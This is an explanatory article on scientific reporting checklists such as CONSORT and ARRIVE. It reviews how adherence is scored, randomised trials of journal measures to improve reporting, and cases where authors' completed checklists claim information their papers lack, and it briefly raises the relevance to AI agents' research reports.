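# Reporting checklists in science: what adherence shows about the quality of a study, and what that implies for research done by AI agents

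## What reporting checklists are and what they were made to do

A reporting guideline is a published list, usually a checklist, of the minimum information that a paper on a given type of study should contain. Each item names one thing the paper should state, such as how the researchers chose the number of participants or who paid for the work. The best-known guideline is CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, which covers randomised trials in medicine and dates from 1996. Many journals expect authors to submit a completed checklist with the manuscript, showing the page where the paper deals with each item.

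The group behind CONSORT did not design it to show that a study is good, though editors and readers can easily take a completed checklist as a sign that it is. It takes evidence to establish how much a complete report reveals about the study. The same question now arises when someone accepts research reports from AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as running experiments and writing them up) because the reports contain a list of required elements.

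### The trial and its safeguards

A randomised trial assigns participants to treatments by chance. Each participant has a known probability of receiving each treatment, and nobody can predict the assignment. Giving the new drug to every second patient, or to patients with even birth dates, does not count as random. If doctors choose who gets the new drug, they may, knowingly or not, choose the patients who would have recovered anyway. Randomisation guards against this selection bias and also tends to balance the groups on characteristics that nobody thought to measure.

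Several safeguards protect that advantage. Allocation concealment hides the next treatment assignment from the staff who enrol participants. After assignment, blinding hides the treatment from people whom the knowledge might influence, such as the participants, those who treat them, and those who measure or analyse the outcomes. Allocation can always be concealed, but blinding is not always possible. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trial comparing the pain of drawing blood from the ear and from the thumb.

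An intention-to-treat analysis keeps every participant in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever treatment they actually received. Dropping people who stopped taking a drug can undo the balance that randomisation created, because they may differ from those who continued. Risk of bias is a reader's structured judgement of how likely it is that flaws in a study's methods distorted its result. Readers can make that judgement only if the paper describes the methods.

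### Why medical journals adopted a list

For a long time, many papers on randomised trials did not explain how patients were assigned to treatments. In *Better reporting of randomised controlled trials*, the medical statistician Altman (1996) complained that authors could, and often did, hide their procedures by writing only the word "randomised". Readers could not tell from that word whether a computer had generated the sequence or a doctor had simply alternated between two treatments. The problem did not fade quickly. *The CONSORT statement* (Moher, Schulz and Altman, 2001) cites a review of 122 trials of a common class of antidepressants, in which only one paper described randomisation adequately.

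The idea of a list for authors was older than CONSORT. DerSimonian and colleagues had suggested that editors could greatly improve trial reports by giving authors a list of items they were strictly expected to report, according to *CONSORT 2010 Explanation and Elaboration* (Moher, Hopewell and colleagues, 2010). In 1994 two groups independently published proposals of this kind, and Drummond Rennie urged them in a *JAMA* editorial to agree on one. The result was the original CONSORT statement, which Begg, Cho and colleagues published in *JAMA* in August 1996 as *Improving the quality of reporting of randomized controlled trials. The CONSORT statement*. It had 21 items and a flow chart of patients' progress through the trial. The *BMJ*, *JAMA* and the *Lancet* adopted it at once. From January 1997 the *BMJ* required authors to submit the checklist with page numbers filled in, for its editors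 and referees to use.

Altman wrote that authors should tell readers how they performed the trial "so that they can judge whether the findings are likely to be reliable". The checklist's purpose is to supply the information for that judgment. Hopewell and colleagues similarly describe the current version of CONSORT as "a minimal set of essential items", and add that it "is not meant to be used as a quality assessment instrument".

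The CONSORT group has revised the checklist three times, and several of the changes address cases where authors had met the wording of an item without giving the information it was meant to get. In the 2001 revision, which had 22 items, the group separated some requests that the first version had combined and asked authors to state explicitly whether they had analysed the data by intention to treat. A companion paper explained the reason for each item.

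Nine years later the group removed that phrase. According to *CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Schulz, Altman and Moher, 2010), authors had misused it widely, and it worked better to ask directly for the numbers analysed and whether the analysis kept the original groups. In the 2010 version, which has 25 items, the group also split an item that had covered both the eligibility of participants and the places where investigators collected data, because an author who had reported only the first could still write a page number beside it. The group added the word "mechanism" to the item on allocation concealment so that authors would report the actual steps instead of "imprecise, perhaps banal, assurances of concealment". New items covered trial registration, access to the protocol (the plan that investigators write before a trial starts) and funding.

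Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe the 2025 update in *CONSORT 2025 statement*. They gathered published comments on the old list, surveyed 317 people in the first of three rounds, and settled the wording after a two-day meeting with 30 experts. They added seven items, revised three and deleted one, so the list now has 30 items, divided into 42 entries. The additions include how the investigators handled missing data, how they looked for harms, and how staff delivered the treatment. A new section on open science brings together registration, the protocol and statistical analysis plan, data sharing, and funding and conflicts of interest. The statement keeps the flow diagram, which shows how many people entered the trial, how many went to each group, how many the investigators lost along the way, and how many they analysed.

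CONSORT became the model for a family of guidelines:

- PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses) covers papers that search for and combine all the studies on a question.
- STROBE (Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology) covers research in which investigators observe people without assigning treatments. It comes as three checklists for three designs.
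- ARRIVE covers experiments on laboratory animals.
- SPIRIT, which dates from 2013 and also has a 2025 version, covers trial protocols. Its developers have merged with the CONSORT group and aligned the wording of the two lists.

The EQUATOR Network (Enhancing the Quality and Transparency of Health Research) collects these guidelines, supports the people who write them and promotes their use. The website *GoodReports* uses a questionnaire about authors' studies to help them choose among 16 of the guidelines.

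### One item in detail

Allocation concealment illustrates what a checklist item is for. Suppose investigators draw up a random sequence of treatment assignments, and the nurse who recruits patients can see the list. If the next assignment is placebo and the next patient is very ill, the nurse might ask that patient to come back in a week, or decide that he does not quite meet the entry criteria. The sequence would still be random, but the two groups would no longer contain the same kinds of patient.

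Item 18 of CONSORT 2025 covers how the investigators implemented the allocation sequence and any steps they took to hide it until assignment. A good answer describes a concrete method, such as a central computer or telephone service that releases each assignment only after enrolment, or identical drug containers in numbered order. Envelopes are acceptable if they are opaque, sealed and numbered in sequence, and if staff open them properly. In one model answer that Hopewell and colleagues reprint, the researchers also lined the envelopes with aluminium foil so that nobody could read them against a strong light. They wrote each participant's name and date of birth on the outside, with carbon paper to copy the writing onto the card inside, and filmed the sealed envelope so that a colleague could check it later.

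A weak answer can look quite similar at a glance. *What is the influence of randomisation sequence generation and allocation concealment*, an analysis of physical therapy trials, sorted the answers in published papers into five categories:

| What the paper describes | Classification |
|---|---|
| Central randomisation, for example by telephone | Adequate |
| Sequentially numbered, opaque, sealed envelopes | Adequate |
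| "Sealed envelopes", with no further detail | Inadequate or unclear |
| An open list, birth dates, days of the week | Inadequate or unclear |
| Nothing, or nothing clear | Inadequate or unclear |

In the third row, the authors have mentioned concealment and could truthfully put a page number on the form, but the reader still does not know whether staff could see through the envelopes or open them out of order.

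Readers need to know whether a trial used adequate allocation concealment because it appears to affect the results. Several groups of methodologists have found that trials with inadequate or unclear concealment gave larger estimates of how well treatments work than trials with adequate concealment. Yet most papers don't report concealment clearly. In two of the newer samples that Hopewell and colleagues review, reporting was unclear in 78% and 85% of trials. An evaluation of more than 176,000 trials found that the share reporting allocation concealment rose from 5.1% in 1966–90 to 19.3% in 2010–18.

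### Complete, well done, true

A reader who checks a paper against a checklist learns directly whether the report is complete, meaning that it contains the listed information. For anyone who wants to rely on the result, it matters at least as much whether the investigators did the study well and whether the report accurately describes what they did. In practice, a paper can meet some of these criteria and not others.

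A complete report can describe a poor study. If investigators alternate treatments between successive patients and report exactly that, readers know the allocation method, but the trial is still open to selection bias. CONSORT does not prohibit alternation. Schulz and colleagues write that its items contain no judgement on what authors should have done, and that it is inappropriate to build a "quality score" from the checklist. Ten years later, Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020) made the same point on behalf of the EQUATOR Network's UK centre in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*. They treat the checklists as guidance for writing, and say that a complete report makes a formal assessment of risk of bias possible but does not replace it.

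A study can also be done well but reported poorly. Researchers who checked trial protocols found that investigators may well have concealed allocation properly in some trials whose papers never mention it. An incomplete report leaves readers unsure what was done, but it doesn't show that the methods were bad.

A report can also be complete but untrue. Moher and colleagues cite a survey of 119 trial reports which stated that all participants had been analysed in the groups originally assigned. In 15 of these trials (13%), investigators had in fact excluded patients or moved them between groups. In another survey, researchers asked investigators from 200 "double blind" trials whom they had actually blinded. The answers came in 18 different combinations, and about one trial in five had not blinded participants, healthcare providers or data collectors. Loose use of terms probably explains a good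 part of this, and none of it need involve dishonesty, but readers who relied on the statements were misled either way.

Schulz and colleagues also warned that the guideline itself might lead some authors to "report fictitiously the information suggested by the guidance rather than what was ...". They proposed checking trial protocols, registers and regulators' websites. The open science items on the list help with this. Most other items call for a statement that the reader has to take on trust, but a registration number or a link to the protocol leads to an independent record against which the reader can check those statements. Journals that endorse CONSORT publish more complete reports, but in the accepted manuscript of *CONSORT 2025 Statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues leave open whether this goes beyond "just checking more items" to more faithful and informative reporting. The sentence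 raising this doubt does not appear in the version that the *BMJ* published.

The CONSORT group also hoped that the checklist would improve research itself. Investigators who know before a trial starts that they will have to describe their allocation concealment have a reason to plan for it, and those who run a poor trial should find it harder to publish without exposing its faults. Schulz and colleagues call this a secondary, indirect goal. It depends on authors telling the truth and on somebody reading their answers critically.

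### How auditors score adherence

Researchers who want to know how well papers follow a guideline read a sample of them and rate each item. Adherence is the share of applicable items that a paper adequately reports:

adherence = items adequately reported ÷ items that apply to the study

Adherence is someone else's judgement of what the paper reports, whereas the completed checklist is the authors' own claim.

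Take an imaginary trial and the 42 entries of CONSORT 2025. Four entries do not apply, perhaps because the trial had no blinding and no interim analysis. Of the remaining 38, the paper fully reports 27, partly reports 6 and omits 5. The score now depends on choices that the formula leaves open:

| Rule the auditor adopts | Calculation | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Partly reported counts as not reported | 27 ÷ 38 | 71% |
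| Partly reported counts as half | 30 ÷ 38 | 79% |
| Partly reported counts as reported | 33 ÷ 38 | 87% |
| Strict rule, with inapplicable entries left in the denominator | 27 ÷ 42 | 64% |

The same paper can score anywhere from 64% to 87% depending on how raters count the checklist items, and scores in real audits depend on the same choices. *Methodological quality of radiomic-based prognostic studies in gastric cancer* rated 22 studies against TRIPOD, a guideline for reporting models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome. The raters excluded 7 of the 35 items as inapplicable and found that the average paper met 20.45 of the other 28, or 73%. Dividing by all 35 would have given 58%.

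Partial reporting is common because many items have several parts. For example, item 14 of CONSORT 2025 covers each outcome's measurement variable, analysis metric, method of aggregation and time point. If a paper reports only three of these, an auditor has to decide whether that is enough, and readers of the audit need to know what the auditor decided. In *Methods and results of studies on reporting guideline adherence are poorly reported*, Dal Santo, Rice and colleagues examined 148 audits that used CONSORT, PRISMA, STROBE or STARD (a guideline for studies of diagnostic tests). Only 14, about 10%, explained their ratings well enough for someone else to repeat them, and 129 gave too little information to show how the raters had decided. Sixty-six audits rated items simply as reported or not, 61 used a scale with intermediate levels, two mixed the methods, and 19 did not state which method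 they used. The number of raters was less of a problem, since three-quarters of the audits had at least two people working independently, but readers still need to know what rule the raters applied.

A total score also gives every item equal weight, a weakness Puljak (2019) conceded about her own audit in *Reporting checklists are used as measurement tools for assessing quality*. A paper loses as many points for omitting the allocation mechanism as for omitting the dates of recruitment, though the first omission matters more to a reader worried about bias. Puljak also notes that nobody has validated the checklists as measuring instruments. There is no agreed pass mark either, and *Liquid Biopsy Biomarkers in Metastatic Castration-Resistant Prostate Cancer Treated with Second-Generation Antiandrogens*, a review of cancer studies, set its own at 75%.

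Results for individual items are often more useful than totals. *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies*, another audit against TRIPOD, found that papers adhered to between 16% and 81% of the items, with a median of 44%. Six items were completely reported for at least 75% of the 170 models, and ten for less than 25%. An overall interpretation of the results, which authors would probably have written even without a guideline, was reported for 96% of the models.

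Despite these difficulties, the broad finding that health research is poorly reported still holds. In the sample of Dal Santo and colleagues, 90 audits gave a clear verdict in their abstracts. Of these, 84 found reporting inadequate, and none of the six favourable ones explained how its raters had coded the items. Exact percentages are less trustworthy. If one audit reports 60% adherence in surgery and another 75% in cardiology, the difference may come from the papers or from the raters' rules, and readers usually cannot tell which. Comparisons within a single audit are much safer because the same people apply the same rules to both groups of papers.

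## What happens when journals require a checklist, and when someone checks it

Low adherence might mean that nobody makes authors use the list. Journals can only recommend the guideline, or they can go further and ask for a completed form, prompt peer reviewers to look for the items, or have a trained person compare the paper with the list and tell the authors what is missing. Researchers have studied all of these measures, in several cases with trials that randomised manuscripts.

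### Endorsement

Journal endorsement is the mildest measure, and it covers a wide range of policies. In *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT if it had published an editorial in support, recommended or required CONSORT in its instructions to authors, or required a completed checklist or flow diagram.

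Most journals that endorse CONSORT do not ask authors for a completed checklist. Shamseer, Hopewell and colleagues (2016), in *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, read the instructions to authors of 168 leading medical journals in 2014 and found that 106 (63%) mentioned CONSORT, up from 22% of a similar sample in 2003. Of those 106, 44 required authors to use the guideline, 56 recommended it, and six were unclear. Only 38 asked for a completed checklist with the manuscript. None cited the long explanatory papers that describe a good answer to each item, although most linked to the CONSORT website.

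Turner and colleagues gathered 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Their main comparison was between trials in endorsing journals and trials in other journals, on 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details of blinding and a total score. Reporting was better in the endorsing journals on 25 of the 27, and five of these differences were statistically significant at a strict 1% level. The largest significant difference for a single item was in allocation concealment, which trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe adequately (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61). Their descriptions of how the investigators generated the random sequence and chose the sample size were about 1.6 times as likely to be adequate, but their descriptions of the treatments were no better.

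The absolute figures are less encouraging. Shamseer and colleagues point out that only 45% of the trials in endorsing journals described allocation concealment adequately, compared with 22% in other journals.

It is also doubtful how much of the difference endorsement caused. None of the 50 evaluations was randomised, and journals that endorse CONSORT probably differ from others in many ways. They may have stricter editors, employ statisticians, or attract large trials run by experienced teams who would have written fuller reports anyway. Two later trials of peer review give some direct evidence of this problem, because papers on larger studies and papers in higher-impact journals were reported more completely whether or not the reviewers were prompted.

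Comparing the same journals before and after they endorsed CONSORT removes some of these differences, but reporting may have been improving over the years anyway. Turner and colleagues found only 11 such evaluations, and for 15 of the 27 outcomes, fewer than five had any data. They also could not find out whether anyone at the endorsing journals checked manuscripts against the list, so their average mixes journals that did with journals that only printed a statement of support. Three of the five authors disclosed that they belonged to the CONSORT executive. Turner and colleagues cautiously conclude that endorsement "may benefit" reporting and that nothing suggests it does harm.

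### A required form that nobody checks

A randomised trial can separate the effect of a checklist from the effect of the journal that asks for it. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) ran such a trial, IICARus, at *PLOS ONE* and reported it in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*. The journal then published about 5,000 papers a year describing experiments on live animals. It encouraged authors to follow the ARRIVE guideline but did not ask them to submit a checklist.

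Between March and June 2015 the investigators randomised 1,689 newly submitted manuscripts. Half went through the usual process. For the other half, the journal emailed the authors that they had to complete an ARRIVE checklist, with the page number for each item, before the manuscript could advance. Authors who did not send one received a second request, and if they still sent nothing, the manuscript went forward anyway. No one compared the checklists with the manuscripts. The authors, academic editors and peer reviewers did not know that a trial was under way.

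The journal eventually accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 340 from the control group and 332 from the checklist group. (The abstract gives the total as 762, evidently a misprint.) Trained assessors who did not know which group a paper came from scored each one against 38 subitems of the guideline. Two scored every paper independently, and a third settled disagreements.

The trial's primary outcome was whether a paper met all 38 subitems, and no paper in either group did. This standard was so strict that it could hardly have shown a difference between the groups, so the secondary results are more informative. The median paper reported 36.8% of the relevant subitems in the control group and 39.5% in the checklist group. Only the subitem on animal husbandry clearly improved, from 52.1% of papers in the control group to 74.1% in the checklist group. Authors may have responded to it because it lists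 the specific facts to report, such as the light cycle, temperature, food and water, and laboratories usually have these to hand.

The checklist did little to improve the reporting of safeguards against bias, which matter more to a reader. Five papers in the control group and three in the checklist group reported all four basic points: randomisation, blinding, the exclusion of animals and the calculation of sample size. Reporting of two of these may have improved. The share of papers stating whether the researchers had assigned animals at random was 29.1% in the control group and 41.5% in the checklist group, and the share reporting a sample size calculation was 3.5% and 7.6%. The investigators did not test these differences for significance. Reporting of blinded assessment was about 19% in both groups.

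Authors returned a completed checklist for 301 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group. The results looked much the same when Hair and colleagues counted only those papers, so refusal to fill in the form does not explain the overall result. Most authors evidently completed the form without adding much to the paper. The request also delayed manuscripts, which spent a median of nine days in the editorial office instead of six, partly because that figure includes the time authors took to reply.

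The form itself may have been at fault, since CONSORT has separate extensions for particular kinds of trial, such as those that randomise whole clinics or test surgery, and an author may need to combine several lists. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues built a website that merged the relevant lists into one, and tested it in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (2016). They recruited 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a form. The journals sent authors who were revising a manuscript to the website, which randomly gave them either the merged checklist and a flow diagram or the flow diagram alone. The investigators told the first group to report the items on the checklist and send the completed checklist to the editor.

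Revised manuscripts in the checklist group adequately reported an average of 51% of the selected items, against 47% in the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2 to 10 percentage points, so a modest benefit is possible, but the interval excludes the 15-point benefit the investigators had hoped for. The trial analysed 197 manuscripts instead of the planned 302. The investigators had to exclude 127 that authors had registered, mostly because they did not report randomised trials, although journal staff had been asked to send the link only for randomised trials. In nearly a quarter of the remaining manuscripts, the authors chose a checklist extension that did not apply or missed one that did. People who cannot tell which checklist applies to a study are unlikely to benefit much from a checklist alone.

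### Reminding peer reviewers

Peer reviewers already read the manuscript closely, so asking them to look for missing items adds almost no work for the journal. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) tested such a request in two randomised trials. CONSORT-PR covered manuscripts reporting clinical trial results at seven journals, and SPIRIT-PR covered manuscripts describing trial protocols at *BMJ Open*. Reviewers in the intervention groups received an additional email that listed and briefly explained ten important and often poorly reported items. It asked them to check the manuscript for these items and request any that were missing.

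The published papers barely differed:

| Trial | Papers analysed | Adherence with reminder | Adherence without | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-PR | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| SPIRIT-PR | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

Adherence in the trial reports was already fairly high, which left less room to improve and could partly explain their results. This can't explain the results for the protocols, where more than half of the items were still inadequately reported.

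Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025), in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, examined the reviewers' comments on 533 of the manuscripts to find out why the effect was missing. With the reminder, at least one reviewer asked for clarification on an average of 2.1 of the ten items per manuscript, compared with 1.3 without it, a difference of 8.0 percentage points in the share of items. Reviewers mentioned a reporting guideline by name for 47% of manuscripts with the reminder and 24% without it. Some of those mentions did little to help authors, because reviewers who got the reminder were also more likely to state that all the items were adequately reported (14% of manuscripts, compared with 4.5%).

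Ramirez and colleagues report that the gap of 8.0 points shrank to 4.2 when they counted only requests on manuscripts later published, and to 2.6 when they counted only requests that authors met. They conclude that rejected manuscripts and unresponsive authors diluted the effect.

The part about rejection is less convincing than it looks. Their calculation drops the requests made on unpublished manuscripts but still divides by all the manuscripts submitted, so the gap would shrink even if the reminder worked equally well on every paper. Their counts also allow a calculation for published papers alone, of which there were 150 with the reminder and 152 without:

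| Average per published paper | With reminder | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Items that reviewers asked authors to clarify | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Of these, items adequately reported in print | 1.2 | 0.7 |

On this count, rejection made almost no difference to the effect in the published papers. The effect shrank mainly because authors dealt adequately with only about 55% of the items that reviewers had queried, which left a benefit of about half an item per paper. Both trials are compatible with a benefit of that size, but it is smaller than the one additional item in ten that the investigators had set as worthwhile.

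Speich and colleagues suggest that unpaid reviewers have little time for another task and may know the guidelines no better than authors do. They also cite a trial by Jones and colleagues that gave reviewers more concrete information, the main outcome that the investigators had publicly registered before the study. This did not make published papers more likely to match the register.

### A trained checker with specific requests

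The most direct approach is to have someone who knows the guideline read the manuscript and write to the authors about each gap. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, tested this at *BMJ Open*, which already required a completed CONSORT checklist. They assigned 12 manuscripts on randomised trials to the usual peer review and 12 to an additional check. All 24 had been submitted with the checklist, so the experiment measured what the additional check added to it.

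The checker was Blanco, then a doctoral student who had worked on reporting guidelines for two years. He concentrated on eight items that readers need to judge risk of bias, including allocation concealment, blinding and the number of participants lost from each group. He used the authors' checklist to find the relevant passages and judged whether they gave all the required information. He then wrote a report listing each gap, with a request and a model sentence from the CONSORT explanatory paper. One sample request was to specify who was blinded and "not just state that it was a double-blind randomised trial". The editor sent this report to the authors with the ordinary reviews.

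Before revision, the manuscripts adequately reported fewer than five of the eight items on average, despite the completed forms. After revision, the average was 7.01 in the group with the additional check and 5.68 in the control group. The difference, adjusted for starting scores, was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Two senior researchers who did not know which manuscripts had received the check scored them independently.

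These averages include assigned scores for six manuscripts, three from each group, that editors rejected after peer review and that therefore had no revised version to score. The investigators gave each one eight minus its starting score, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported trial is a kind of editorial success. This makes the averages hard to interpret, but it did not create the difference between the groups. Among the 18 manuscripts that authors revised, the adjusted difference was larger, at 1.75 items. Six of the nine checked manuscripts reached the maximum score and two others improved. In the control group, three of nine improved, mostly because an ordinary reviewer had happened to raise the point.

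The result depends on what one assumes about the six manuscripts, out of 24, whose outcomes are missing. If the rejected manuscripts in the checked group would not have improved and those in the control group would have reached the maximum score, the difference falls to 0.03 items. Blanco and colleagues reasonably consider this worst case very unlikely, since none of the control manuscripts that improved reached the maximum. Still, different assumptions can move the estimate from almost nothing to 2.62 items, and the trial involved only one checker at one journal.

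Other evidence on expert checking is more mixed than some summaries suggest. In an earlier trial, Cobo and colleagues randomly assigned manuscripts to an additional review by a statistician using reporting guidelines. Speich and colleagues describe a strong improvement in both that trial and Blanco's. But Blanco and colleagues, whose senior author was Cobo, describe the effect in Cobo's trial as slightly positive and smaller than hypothesised. They also mention a dental journal where reporting improved remarkably after editors began checking adherence, but that comparison was over time and not randomised.

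### The Nature journals' mandatory checklist

In May 2013, *Nature* and its sister journals in the life sciences began to require a checklist from authors revising a manuscript. It had ten items, fewer than ARRIVE, and differed in requiring authors to state whether or not they had taken certain measures against bias, and where in the paper they said so.

*Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares papers submitted to these journals before and after the change. The investigators also matched each paper with one on a similar topic from another publisher, to see whether reporting was improving at other journals too. They removed journal names and dates to make it harder for assessors to tell where and when a paper had appeared. The main outcome was the share of papers on live animals that adequately covered all four basic points used in the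 *PLOS ONE* trial. This rose from none of 203 papers to 31 of 189 (16.4%). In the matched papers, it was one of 164 before the change and one of 189 after.

The overall figure is low partly because a paper had to satisfy all four points. Reporting of individual points improved much more. After the change, 68% of papers in the Nature journals addressed randomisation, compared with 12% in the other journals. The figures were 63% and 5% for blinding, 64% and 3% for sample size calculation, and 31% and 12% for the exclusion of animals.

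A paper could pass by stating that the researchers had not used a safeguard, and this was how most papers did pass on randomisation, blinding and sample size. The study's figures separate the two kinds of answer:

| Papers on live animals in Nature journals | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the method of randomisation | 1.8% | 11.2% |
| Of the rest, made some statement about randomisation | 8.3% | 64.2% |
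| Reported blinding | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Of the rest, made some statement about blinding | 1.6% | 55.3% |
| Reported a sample size calculation | 2.0% | 14.8% |
| Of the rest, made some statement about the calculation | 1.6% | 58.4% |

Such admissions are useful to readers, but they mean that most of the improvement was in disclosure, while the reported use of safeguards rose much less. Authors filled in the form after finishing their experiments, so it could hardly have changed how they did those experiments, though it may have influenced later work by laboratories that had come to expect the questions.

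The study is observational, so it shares some of the weaknesses of the comparisons between endorsing and other journals. Reporting in the matched papers from other journals hardly changed, which makes a general trend an unlikely explanation. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of the checklist from the effects of anything else the Nature journals did at the same time, and the investigators think staff editors and reviewers probably also began to pay more attention to reporting. The matched papers also came from 198 different journals, few of them comparable to *Nature* in standing. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, a smaller comparison of 80 papers in *Nature* and *Cell* from 2013 and 2015, reports a similar result.

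### Help while authors are writing

All the measures so far reach authors after they have written a manuscript, when changing it is a chore. Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial*, tested a tool called COBWEB that gives guidance during the first draft. The author writes each part of the methods section in a text box, below the relevant CONSORT item, a list of details to include and an example of good reporting. The list depends on the kind of treatment. For a surgical trial, it includes anaesthesia and care before and after the operation.

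The participants were 41 master's and doctoral students. Each received the protocol of a different real trial and had four hours to write six parts of a methods section. They had the tool for three parts, chosen at random, and only an empty box for the other three. Assessors who did not know which parts used the tool looked for keywords that the investigators had picked from each protocol in advance. On a scale from 0 to 10, the parts written with the tool scored 7.1 and the others 5.0, a difference of 2.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.7).

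The benefit varied by topic. Scores rose from 2.7 to 8.1 for describing the trial's design and from 4.6 to 8.4 for randomisation. Scores for blinding and the definition of outcomes did not clearly improve, though the students had done fairly well on these without help. The parts written with the tool also scored higher than the papers that two prestigious medical journals had published on the same trials (7.1 against 5.4). For that comparison, the assessors knew which texts were which, and they did not judge readability.

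The experiment shows that prompts help writers who have the facts in front of them, but it is less clear that they would help the people who normally write trial reports. The students had no stake in the trial, so they had nothing to gain from leaving out a weakness. If the protocol lacked a detail, they got full credit for noting that it was missing. The comparison also favored the tool, because the control was a blank box without even the checklist item, and the keywords tested for the kind of detail that the tool asked for. A year later, Hopewell and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, wrote that COBWEB still needed testing in real use.

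### Why some measures worked, and what checking costs

Most of the randomised trials can be put roughly on one scale, the difference in adherence in percentage points:

| Trial | What authors or reviewers received | Manuscripts analysed | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues | A form to complete, which nobody checked | 672 | 2.7 (difference between medians) |
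| Hopewell and colleagues | A customised checklist at revision | 197 | 4 (−2 to 10) |
| Speich and colleagues, trial reports | A reminder to reviewers | 243 | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Speich and colleagues, protocols | A reminder to reviewers | 178 | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Blanco and colleagues | Specific requests from a trained checker | 24 | 18 (4 to 32) |
| Barnes and colleagues | Prompts and examples during drafting | 41 | 21 (15 to 27) |

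The trials scored different items in different ways, so small differences between the rows are not meaningful. The gap between the last two rows and the others is too large to dismiss for that reason, but the last two trials, which found a clear effect, were also by far the smallest. They analysed 65 manuscripts between them, 41 of which students wrote as an exercise, while the four trials with little or no effect analysed 1,290. The evidence that unchecked forms and reminders have little effect is therefore much stronger than the evidence that expert checking has a large one.

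Timing doesn't explain the pattern well. Advice during the first draft helped, but Blanco's requests and the customised checklist both reached authors during revision, and only the requests made a clear difference. A short list isn't enough either, because the reviewers' reminder had just ten items. Both measures that worked gave authors an example and a detailed description of what an adequate answer had to contain. Blanco's reports also identified what was missing from each manuscript. An author who has written "double-blind" can believe the paper covers the blinding item, but is much less likely to misunderstand a request to say who was blinded.

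Pressure to respond probably matters too. Blanco's requests arrived with the editor's decision, so authors who wanted to be published had good reason to act on them. But ordinary reviewers' requests arrive the same way, and authors adequately met only about half of those. A separate report on a few gaps may be harder to overlook than one remark among many, but nobody has tested that directly. Ramirez and colleagues recommend that journal staff check that authors have dealt with the requests, a step neither reminder trial included.

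The Nature journals' checklist was also a form, like the one at *PLOS ONE*, but reporting still improved. The two forms differed in several ways. The Nature checklist was shorter, reached authors closer to publication, asked directly whether the researchers had used each safeguard, and probably got more attention from editors. The investigators never saw the completed forms and do not know how strictly editors enforced them, so they can't tell which of these differences mattered.

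Blanco needed an average of 87 minutes to check eight items in a manuscript, and the better manuscripts were no quicker to check than the worse ones. At that rate, checking the 5,000 or so animal papers that *PLOS ONE* was publishing each year would take about 7,250 hours, the full-time work of roughly four people, and checking the whole ARRIVE list would take longer. A journal can save effort by waiting until after the first editorial decision to check manuscripts. Of the 62 trial manuscripts that Blanco and colleagues screened, editors had rejected 34 without sending them to reviewers.

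The checker also needs training, and even trained people disagree. In the *PLOS ONE* trial, agreement between assessors ranged from nearly perfect, on whether the title named the species, to no better than chance, on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one statistical test. Hair and colleagues conclude that guideline developers should test items for agreement and that journals might start with only the most important ones. The journal *Trials* already uses expert reviewers to check adherence, according to Speich and colleagues.

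## Boxes ticked for information the paper does not contain

Few journals can spend an hour and a half checking each manuscript, so editors and readers often have to rely only on the author's answers. The author picks the version of the checklist that fits the study, reads each short item, decides whether the paper covers it, and enters a page number or a yes. Researchers who compared completed checklists with the papers have found mistakes at each of these steps.

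### Twelve CONSORT forms

The journals *Trials*, *BMJ Open* and *PLOS ONE* publish the CONSORT checklists that authors submit, so anyone can compare a checklist with its paper. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) makes this comparison for 12 randomly selected trials from 2016 and the first half of 2017. It covers six items that readers need to judge risk of bias: outcomes, random sequence generation, allocation concealment, blinding, participant flow, and losses and exclusions.

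In six of the trials, the authors filled in the standard CONSORT checklist, although an extension for their type of trial had existed for at least two years. Three trials had randomised groups of people instead of individuals, two were pragmatic trials, which test treatments in ordinary care, and one tested a treatment other than a drug. Journals don't always insist on the right form either. In the later trial of expert checking at *BMJ Open*, 18 of the 24 manuscripts tested treatments other than drugs, but Blanco and colleagues stopped using the extension for such treatments because editors weren't asking for it and authors weren't submitting it.

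The standard form was the right one for the other six trials, and the investigators compared the answers on each form with the published text. Only one paper matched its form on all six items. The worst problems were with the random sequence and allocation concealment.

In one mismatch, the authors had marked allocation concealment as reported. According to the paper, two investigators randomised the order of the test conditions by making a card for each possible order, and "a card was picked blindly for each participant". This shows that chance determined the order, which is the information required for the item on generating the sequence. To judge concealment, readers would also need to know whether the investigators drew the card before or after enrolling the participant, who drew it, and whether that person could put back an unwelcome card. Blanco and colleagues add that picking a card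 does not guarantee that the investigators settled the order before treatment began.

The concealment in this trial may have been adequate, but the paper never describes it. An author who takes "blindly" to mean "concealed" can still tick the box in good faith, and readers who rely on the tick will assume the trial had that safeguard.

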